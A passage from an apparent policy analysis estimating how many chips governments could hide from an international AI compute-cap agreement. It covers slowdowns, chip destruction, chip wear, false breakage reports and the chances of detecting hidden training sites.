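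Suppose that the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP and that a hidden run would have to be ten times larger to give its owner a decisive lead. That run would take 1.17 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 160,000 for two years, which is 0.8 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. A government could gain a large advantage with a fairly small share of the chips, but only if the declared developers did not find better methods in the meantime.

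Declared developers would probably continue to do research under a cap. A hidden project might fall behind despite its larger training run if they kept their methods secret, but if they published them, the project could use the same methods with ten times as much computing power.

#### Under a slowdown

The comparative view is most persuasive when the permitted runs keep growing, because a hidden cluster of fixed size then becomes less dangerous relative to the frontier, even though it is just as capable as before. Suppose that the largest declared run is 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year and doubles every year. A government with 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need 59 days to match that year's largest declared run in the first year, 234 days in the third, and more than two and a half years in the fifth.

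The tolerable share would rise only if the largest permitted run grew faster than the stock of chips. The largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and the stock grew 2.5 times a year, the tolerable share would double annually. If a slowdown limited the growth of runs to twofold a year without slowing chip production, the tolerable share would fall by a fifth each year. Inspectors would then need a more accurate count every year, even though hidden projects would find it harder to keep up with the largest runs. A fixed percentage makes sense only if the largest permitted run and the stock grow at the same rate.

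The comparison must also account for rules that a hidden project can ignore. During a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes, 130,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing the same run during a 60-day wait would take 195,000. A government that used its hidden chips while its rivals waited might catch up with a larger declared project, especially if it had stolen one of that project's models. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to tamper with only one protected device to extract a powerful model, whereas training such a model secretly would take many chips.

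If a model could help its user kill large numbers of people and nobody had a working defence, the number of chips needed to build it would matter even if declared projects were far more advanced. The comparative view therefore depends on the leaders using their advantage to build defences. An agreement could combine the two views by setting a fixed limit on missing chips for the capabilities its parties most wanted to prevent, and raising that limit only after someone had shown that the defences worked.

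#### If governments destroy chips

Two governments could also agree to each destroy a share of their chips. Destruction is easier to verify than how a chip is used, but the governments would need to know roughly how many chips each had.

Suppose a country has a million chips, hides 100,000 of them, declares the rest, and then destroys half of the declared chips. The hidden chips rise from 10 percent of its stock to 18 percent. Each round of destruction would therefore require a more accurate count of the remaining chips, relative to both the original stock and the other country's remaining chips.

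### Hidden chips wear out

A hidden stock shrinks as chips break down, unless someone can replace them. If 10 percent of hidden chips failed each year, a stock of 200,000 would fall to about 118,000 in five years, still just enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If 20 percent failed each year, about 66,000 would be left, and the same run would take almost six months.

Chip failures would hinder a project even less if it began immediately. Over five years, about 6,400 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if none broke. With 10 percent failing each year, the project would need to start with about 8,200. Those chips would make up 0.04 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 and draw about eight megawatts, less than the smallest sites reliably detected by satellite.

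Such a long run makes sense mainly under a strict halt. For the first several years, lengthening the run reduces the number of chips needed much more than wear increases it. Inspectors who planned to wait for the missing chips to wear out would also have to allow for spares that a government had kept switched off, which would presumably last longer.

Chip failures also create a problem for the register. If 5 percent of a stock of 20.2 million chips failed each year, and owners could remove them from the register just by reporting them as broken, about a million chips would leave the register annually. That is more than eight times as many as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. A few false reports among them would be hard to notice.

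For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues treats every broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. It forbids owners to destroy chips without supervision or to resell the parts without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, giving owners a reason to hand them in rather than keep them.

### Finding a project by other means

The formula for the tolerable share assumes that inspectors rely only on the chip count. In practice, they would also look for the project, and a large one is easier to find. This could justify a larger tolerance for some runs than the table gives.

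A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would draw about 117 megawatts. Sites become hard to recognise from above when they have fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a government would have to split the run across at least 12 sites to keep each one below that size. If inspectors had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 46 percent chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 90 percent, they would need about a 17 percent chance of finding each site.

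The chances would probably not be independent, because a government that had found a good way to hide one site would use it for the others. The real probability could therefore be lower. But finding one site could lead inspectors to contractors and delivery records that the sites shared.

People could also reveal the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and their agreement would include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If a few hundred of these people stopped publishing and moved to the same city, an intelligence agency might notice, whether or not any chips were missing. MIRI expects that a project spread over very small sites would need tens of thousands of them. Technicians would visit each site for setup and repairs, and MIRI thinks a government could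 not be sure that they would all keep quiet.

These methods help least where the tolerable share of missing chips is smallest. A handful of engineers could run the 117 H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, using published methods in an ordinary building. Under a 10²⁴ limit, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.0006 percent of the world's chips and would have little chance of finding the rest by satellite. Under a 10²⁷ limit, they could miss a thousand times as many chips, and a government that wanted to use those chips quickly would need a very large site or a great many people.
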